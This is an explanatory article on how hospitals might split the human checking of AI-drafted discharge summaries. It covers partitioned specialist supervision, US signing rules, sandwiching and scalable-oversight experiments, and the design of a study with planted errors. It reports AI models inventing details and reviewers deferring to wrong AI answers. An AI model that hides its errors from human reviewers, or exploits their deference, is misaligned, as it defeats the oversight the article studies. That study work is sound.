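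A reviewer may give no verdict on a claim for three reasons, and each needs a different response. If the source doesn't settle the claim, someone has to find a better source or ask the clinician who made the decision. If the claim is outside the reviewer's scope, the software should reassign it. If the reviewer ran out of time, the same reviewer or a colleague can finish the check later. In all three cases, the claim counts as unchecked until someone gives a verdict, so that reviewers can't get a perfect record by declining difficult claims.

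Too many referrals would recreate the original problem. If reviewers referred 10 percent of 40 claims to the physician who signs, the physician would have four extra questions to answer, which is manageable. At 50 percent, the physician would have 20, which is half the work the hospital would be paying three people to do.

### Partitioned human supervision

The gastroenterologist's answers were of little use outside gastroenterology. Yin and colleagues estimate an AI system's accuracy with partitioned human supervision, which avoids this problem because each specialist judges only their own field.

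Call the system's accuracy A and the number of options K. For each question, the researchers choose a specialist at random, and the calculation uses the questions on which the specialist says no. If the system's answer is right, it can't be the option that the specialist rejected. If the answer is wrong, it is one of K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist is equally likely to have rejected any of them. The system then avoids the rejected option with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Its overall rate of avoiding rejected options, q, is therefore:

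q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2)/(K − 1) = (A + K − 2)/(K − 1)

Rearranging this gives the estimate of accuracy:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and a system that avoids 95 percent of rejected options, A is 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85 percent. In 100 questions, the system would choose the rejected option five times. The specialist rejects one of the three wrong options at random, so these five cases are only about a third of the system's errors, and the total is about 15.

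The hospital has to choose the specialists at random. If it always asked the specialist whose field seemed most relevant, a "no" would tend to rule out the most tempting wrong answer, which is also the one the AI system is most likely to give. In the extreme case, all 15 wrong answers would match a rejected option. The system would then avoid only 85 percent of rejected options, and the formula would estimate its accuracy at 55 percent when it was really 85.

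Yin and colleagues tested the method with verdicts generated from known answers, so their simulated specialists were never wrong or unsure. For a set of medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, the estimate was 68.8 percent using rejections and 70.4 percent using ordinary answers. The method did worse on a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 possible industries, where the estimates were 10.8 and 19.4 percent and the one from rejections was very imprecise.

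A clinical summary doesn't fit the method because all of its claims must be true, whereas a multiple-choice question has one right option. A specialist's "yes" settles a multiple-choice question, but a pharmacist's "yes" on a summary leaves the wound care unchecked. One justified "no" shows that a summary needs correcting, whereas in a multiple-choice question it leaves several possible answers. If each of four sections had a 90 percent chance of being free of errors, and errors in different sections were independent, only 66 percent of summaries would be entirely correct.

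Omissions are also a problem, because nobody can reject an option that isn't on the page. With cross-scope errors, every specialist might truthfully report no problem in their own field while the summary is still wrong. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may need revising for open-ended problems that are hard to turn into multiple-choice questions.

A hospital could still use it for the narrower purpose of finding out how often an AI tool names the right main diagnosis. The hospital could ask randomly chosen specialists whether each patient's diagnosis belonged to their field.

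### Who has to sign

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) requires hospitals that take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, to include a discharge summary in the medical record. The summary must give the outcome of the stay, where the patient went next and the arrangements for follow-up care. The hospital has 30 days after discharge to complete the record. Under the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2021), the person responsible for providing or evaluating a service must authenticate the entry about it with a written or electronic signature.

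The physician responsible for the patient may ask a covering physician who knows the case to write the summary. The responsible physician may also delegate it to another qualified professional, such as a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, as far as state law and hospital policy allow. Federal inspectors expect the writer to sign, date and time the summary, and the responsible physician to co-sign it if the writer is not a physician.

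Under these rules, a hospital can divide the checking, but a pharmacist's or clerk's approval does not replace the physician's signature. A nurse practitioner, who has advanced training and may diagnose and prescribe, also differs from the bedside nurse who checks the care section. The rules are based on a human writer, so they don't directly specify who "writes" an AI draft. On a cautious reading, the clinician who adopts the draft becomes responsible for all of it.

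Under federal guidance, a practitioner who authenticates a colleague's order takes responsibility for the order being complete, accurate and final. This guidance applies to orders, not summaries, but a physician would be unwise to assume that co-signing a summary carries much less responsibility. ICD10monitor's *Updates to CMS CoP Interpretive Guidelines* reports that CMS has updated its guidance for hospitals, so a hospital should check the current wording and its state's law before assigning roles.

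The 30-day limit is much too long for the next clinician, who may see the patient within days. If a question is still open when the patient leaves, the hospital can send the summary with a visible note of what is unresolved and who will settle it. A physician can honestly sign a summary with the note "the reason for the lower furosemide dose is unconfirmed", but can't honestly sign one that presents a guess as fact.

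The research on double-checking also bears on when the physician should see the other reviewers' work. The summary should already include their corrections, because the physician needs accurate facts to judge how they fit together. The reviewers' approvals should stay hidden until the physician has checked the clinical reasoning and the claims that draw on more than one scope. In the invented case, the physician would read a summary that now includes the pending biopsy and the correct creatinine value. The physician would then have to state who will decide about restarting apixaban before seeing whether the pharmacist had accepted the word "stopped".

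## Testing whether AI-assisted reviewers can stand in for specialists

The worked example above uses invented catch rates because nobody seems to have published real ones for a divided check. The rate is hardest to guess for a reviewer who uses AI to judge claims outside their own training, such as a nurse checking a cardiology plan. Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021 to study people in this position. In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts answer questions with help from AI, and experts mark their answers. Researchers improve the method and repeat the experiment until the non-experts have a method that works the first time, when no expert is available to mark the answers.

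### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran the first test in 2022, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists of exam questions, many on professional subjects that most people never study. QuALITY's questions are about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read a whole story. They could chat with a language model however they liked.

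| Correct answers | Exam questions (MMLU) | Stories (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (estimates from earlier work) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

These scores are out of date, since current models do far better on such exams without any help, but the pattern is still of interest. People using the model scored higher than either the model or people alone, but remained about 15 to 17 percentage points below the experts.

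The experiment had results from only four people per task. The researchers dropped a fifth person from each group for scoring too high unaided (84 and 89 percent), because a sandwiching experiment needs people who perform worse than the model. They also showed participants the correct answer after every question, whereas a hospital reviewer would rarely find out which verdicts had been wrong. This feedback seems to have taught participants little, as their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 percent between the first and second halves.

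Participants were also overconfident. Their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 exam questions, and it was wrong on 19 percent of those 84.

The story task is more like checking a clinical summary, because the answer is in a text that the reviewer has no time to read. Participants found it most reliable to ask the model for a quotation and then look for it in the story. The model helped less with questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent things.

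### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suggest a less encouraging explanation for the exam results, which is that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the others. In the transcripts, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. If questioning the model had exposed its mistakes, longer conversations should have led to more correct answers. But people probably also asked more about harder questions, so the transcripts can't show whether questioning the model helped.

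Some arithmetic shows how much this strategy could achieve. Let k be the share of questions a person can answer for certain and m the model's accuracy on the rest:

Score together = k + (1 − k) × m

Someone who knows 43 percent of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 57 percent alone, as the participants did. If the same person instead accepts a model's answers on the questions they don't know, and the model is right 57.2 percent of the time, they will score 75.6 percent, close to the 75.4 percent that the participants scored with the model's help.

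This close match doesn't prove they used the strategy. The model may well have been weaker on the questions that people found hard. If so, they must have done something more to reach 75.4 percent. But the match shows that a person and a model together can beat either one alone, even if the person never catches a mistake on an unfamiliar subject.

If the model is equally accurate on all questions, the reviewer adds k × (1 − m) to the model's score. That is about 18 percentage points in this example, but only 2 if the model is right 95 percent of the time. The gain is also close to zero for a reviewer who knows almost nothing about the subject, however accurate the model is.

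Suppose a nurse uses an AI checker to review cardiology plans that contain 40 errors, and the checker flags 28 of them. The nurse can recognise a quarter of the errors unaided, such as an instruction to stand on a scale every morning for a patient who can't stand safely. The nurse accepts the checker's result on everything else. Together they catch 31 errors, which are the 28 the checker flagged and a quarter of the 12 it missed.

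In a study comparing this nurse with and without AI, the catch rate would rise from 25 to 78 percent. But the checker alone would have caught 70 percent, and the nurse caught only three errors that the checker missed. The checker also missed the other nine, and the nurse didn't know enough to recognize them.

The results on the story questions are more encouraging. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on these questions, and they point out that deferring only when you don't know the answer is little use if you haven't read the story. A reviewer who can open the source record is in a similar position when checking accuracy, but the record may not contain the answer to a clinical check, so the objection fully applies there.

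### Checking an AI that is usually right

The same team ran two experiments of their own, described more fully in an earlier version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

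People scored about 55 percent before talking to the AI and 71 percent afterwards. Copying its original answers would have given them 75 percent.

Each of the 192 participants had one question that the AI had originally got wrong. Of these participants, 72 (38 percent) ended up with the right answer, which is below the 50 percent expected from guessing. In 20 of the 72 conversations, the AI had switched to supporting the correct answer. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. These 40 cases were real oversight, but the researchers doubt that looking for contradictions would work with a model that stayed consistent when it was wrong.

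Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. They did better than the others when the AI was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. Their overall accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for those who saw no arguments, and neither group was more accurate than the AI.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer, were told that such answers were usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to look into. Accuracy was 73 percent with the list and 74 percent without it, while the AI alone again scored 75 percent.

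People became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. One participant concluded that the answer must be correct because nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI." The suggested questions were not much help. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, specialists thought only 39 percent of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one.

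A hospital reviewer could easily make the same mistake. Someone checking whether the team had "stopped" apixaban might read three notes consistent with the word, gain confidence and never reach the gastroenterologist's plan. Still, these experiments used models from 2023 and topics on which a web search may not settle the question. Recchia and colleagues say their results apply to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

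### Pharmacists with a language model

Ong and colleagues tested AI help with pharmacists' hospital work. They wrote 40 complicated patient cases across 16 specialties, with 91 prescribing errors based on ones that pharmacists in Singapore had reported. Six pharmacists reviewed some cases alone and others with the output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at least a day apart. A panel of senior pharmacists and physicians had already agreed on the answers.

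| | Errors correctly identified | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists alone | 46% | 52% |
| AI alone (earlier validation) | 51% | 35% |
| Pharmacists with AI | 61% | 57% |

The last column is the best sign that the pharmacists used their own judgement. Almost two-thirds of the AI's flags were wrong, so if the pharmacists had accepted them all, they would have raised many more false alarms. The AI alone found 52 percent of the errors that could cause serious harm, and the pharmacists with AI found 66 percent.

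However, the overall differences in accuracy between the three arrangements were not statistically significant (p = 0.38). With only six pharmacists, the study could easily have missed a real benefit or produced an apparent one by chance.

The AI may also have made pharmacists worse at the important task of identifying dosing problems. They identified 52 percent of these problems alone and 43 percent with the AI, a drop that a hospital would miss if it looked only at the 61 percent figure. Ong and colleagues note that the model had not learned from a curated, up-to-date set of dosing guidelines. They also cite other researchers' finding that inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists less accurate.

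This task differs from verifying a summary. The pharmacists made a clinical judgement about whether the treatment was right, and had about 12 minutes for a case with one clinical note and a prescription. A summary reviewer has to find the relevant passages in a much longer record. The pharmacists were also working in their own field, so their results are evidence that AI can help a medicines specialist, but provide little evidence about whether a nurse or clerk using AI could stand in for one.

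### Generalists answering specialists' questions

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a sandwiching experiment. It used 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists in ten fields. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated how appropriate each of 4,249 possible actions was and how much harm a wrong decision about it could cause. A 2026 update added a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians, who each wrote plans for six of the cases. For two cases they could use only ordinary references, for two they could also chat with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked.

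An AI grader compared each plan with the ratings. Plans gained points for appropriate actions and lost points for inappropriate ones, with more weight on those that could cause serious harm. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (kappa 0.80 versus 0.78 between physicians).

The physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than leading models working alone on the same cases. Their conversations with GPT-5.4 were short, averaging 1.8 exchanges per case, and they left many of its good suggestions out of their plans. Adding all its recommendations to their own would have earned them a higher score than either their actual plans or the AI alone, so they must have known useful things that were missing from the AI's recommendations.

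Unlike the nurse who defers too readily, these physicians did not defer readily enough. An AI checker could reduce this problem by prompting the reviewer to accept or reject each suggestion, but the reviewer would then lose time on every wrong suggestion.

The comparison with AI alone may be somewhat unfair to the physicians. The grader often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Many of the omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which some physicians may not have thought they needed to write down, although the instructions asked for completeness.

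Writing a plan also differs from checking one. A physician leaves out a blood test because they didn't think of it, but a reviewer may miss an omission because they didn't open the right list. Wu and colleagues gave each physician a written outpatient case, with no long record to search. Their generalists had trained, at least briefly, in every field they were asked about, while a nurse reviewing a cardiology plan starts with less of that knowledge.

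### Planted errors in messages to patients

In 2025, Biro and colleagues ran a test much closer to checking a summary. They asked 20 primary care physicians to edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists as a misspelled medicine name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that mistook a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child for a stomach bug.

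Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90 percent of the physicians said they found the drafts trustworthy.

Between 35 and 45 percent of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65 percent missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in place.

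These physicians were experts in the subject, yet they caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions and of the factual errors, so a test of divided review shouldn't assume that specialists catch nearly everything. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians caught both at about the same rate, whereas AI checkers are much worse at catching omissions than factual errors. People might therefore add most by checking for omissions.

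With four errors and 20 physicians, the study had only 80 chances to catch an error. It had no group working without AI drafts and no separate group of specialists, so it can't show what help would have achieved. But a test of divided review could copy several of its features: most of the drafts were sound, the researchers knew where the errors were, and an error counted as caught only if the physician dealt with it before sending the message.

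### A test for divided review

The materials could come from the records of patients who have already gone home, so no one is waiting for the result. An AI tool would draft a summary from each record. The researchers would correct most of the drafts, plant errors in some, and leave others as the tool wrote them.

A doctor's own summary is a poor answer key for testing reviewers. Fox and colleagues used AI models to audit 98 clinician-written notes from public collections and found that every note differed from its consultation in at least one way that mattered. Researchers testing reviewers should therefore build the key from the source record, using a written standard for what counts as an error.

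Omissions are hard to plant. In the notes Fox and colleagues prepared, 32 percent of the facts they examined appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed a check by several AI models. In most of the others, the fact was still present somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. An awkward gap would make a planted omission easier for reviewers to spot than a real one.

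Planted errors have a known total, but they may not resemble the mistakes that AI tools make. The unaltered drafts contain those mistakes, though someone has to find them first. Two specialists could search the drafts separately. If one found 30 errors, the other found 24, and 18 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 30 × 24 / 18, or 40. The true number is probably higher, since errors that are hard for one specialist to find tend to be hard for the other.

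Four groups would then check comparable drafts.

| Group | How it works | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow reviewer alone | Checks the assigned claims and looks for omissions, using the source record | Gives the starting point |
| Narrow reviewer with AI | Does the same with the help planned for that role | Tests the proposed arrangement |
| AI alone | The researchers accept every flag automatically | Shows what the reviewer adds |
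| Specialist | Checks the same claims and omissions without AI | Sets the target |

The scope determines which narrow reviewer to compare with which specialist. A study could compare a pharmacy technician with a pharmacist on medicines, and a nurse with a cardiologist on the heart failure plan. Errors that span more than one scope need a separate comparison in which a whole team checks the same summary, because it would be unfair to blame a single reviewer for missing them.

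Reviewers would read the specialists' notes in the patient's record, as they would at work. They would not see the specialists' verdicts on the summary until everyone had finished and the researchers had scored the results. Reviewers could practise on other drafts beforehand, but nobody would tell them during the test which answers were right.

The researchers would have to report false alarms beside every catch rate, because anyone can catch all the errors by flagging every claim. They should also report results separately by scope, to show whether reviewers do well on medicines but poorly on wounds, and for omissions, to show whether reviewers make up for the AI's main weakness. Splitting the results by whether the AI was right or wrong would test the objection that reviewers defer to it. If nurses alone catch 40 percent of the errors that the AI misses, but only 20 percent once they can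 see its verdicts, the verdicts are making them overlook errors they could catch on their own.

### The share of the gap closed

A hospital needs to know how far AI help brings a reviewer towards a specialist's performance:

Share of gap closed = (assisted − alone) / (specialist − alone)

If nurses catch 45 percent of the errors alone and 66 percent with AI, while specialists catch 75 percent, then AI assistance closes 21 of the 30 percentage points between nurses and specialists, or 70 percent of the gap. By the same formula, participants in the 2022 experiment closed about 55 percent of the gap on the exam questions and 63 percent on the stories.

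This figure isn't enough on its own. If the AI alone catches 70 percent of the errors, the nurses close 70 percent of the gap and still do worse than the AI alone. So the reviewer and AI together should also have to beat the AI alone, at a similar rate of false alarms. The exam participants passed this test in 2022, but the participants in both experiments by Recchia and colleagues failed it.

The share is also imprecise. With 150 errors per group, the 70 percent in this example would have a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 40 to 100 percent. The share becomes almost meaningless when the reviewer's catch rate without AI is already close to the specialist's, because a small change in either rate then changes the share a lot. Researchers should report the catch rates as well.

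Finding no significant difference between nurses and specialists isn't enough to show that nurses match them, because a very small study would nearly always find none. The hospital has to decide beforehand how much smaller a share of errors it would accept nurses catching. If it would accept a shortfall of 10 percentage points, and both groups really catch 75 percent of errors, the study needs about 294 errors per group to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a larger shortfall.

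### How many errors to plant

For a simpler comparison, suppose the researchers want to tell a catch rate of 60 percent from one of 75 percent. They accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference that isn't real and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. Those choices give the multiplier 7.85 in the usual formula:

Errors per group = 7.85 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.15² ≈ 150

This assumes that the verdicts are independent, but some reviewers are more careful than others, so 15 verdicts from one person contain less information than 15 from different people. If each reviewer sees 15 planted errors and results within a reviewer correlate at 0.05, the researchers must multiply the total by 1 + (15 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.7. They then need about 255 errors, or 17 reviewers, per group. At a correlation of 0.10, they would need 360 errors and 24 reviewers.

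If the 17 reviewers all saw the same 15 errors, the result would depend heavily on which errors the researchers chose. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, differences between questions were about three times as large as differences between people. It would be better to plant many different errors and use the same set in every group.

Reviewers' time is another constraint. Four of the 18 drafts in the patient message study had errors. At that rate, a reviewer would have to read about 68 drafts to encounter 15 errors, which would take more than 11 hours at ten minutes per draft. Planting more errors in each draft would save time, but reviewers might notice and become more careful than they are at work. Spreading the drafts over several weeks seems preferable.

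Showing that the pair beats the AI can take a much larger study. Distinguishing a 66 percent catch rate from a 60 percent one would take about 1,000 errors per group if the pair and the AI reviewed different errors. Comparing them on the same errors takes fewer. Suppose that, out of all the errors, the nurses catch 10 percent that the AI missed and overlook 4 percent that it found. About 300 errors would then be enough, before allowing for differences between reviewers.

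Results for errors that the AI misses are the hardest to obtain. If the AI misses a third of 150 planted errors, each group has only 50 such errors, and the study could reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more between nurses with and without help. To include more missed errors, the researchers could first run the AI on a large pool of errors and choose a set in which it misses half. They would then have to reweight the results to match the AI's usual miss rate before reporting an overall catch rate.
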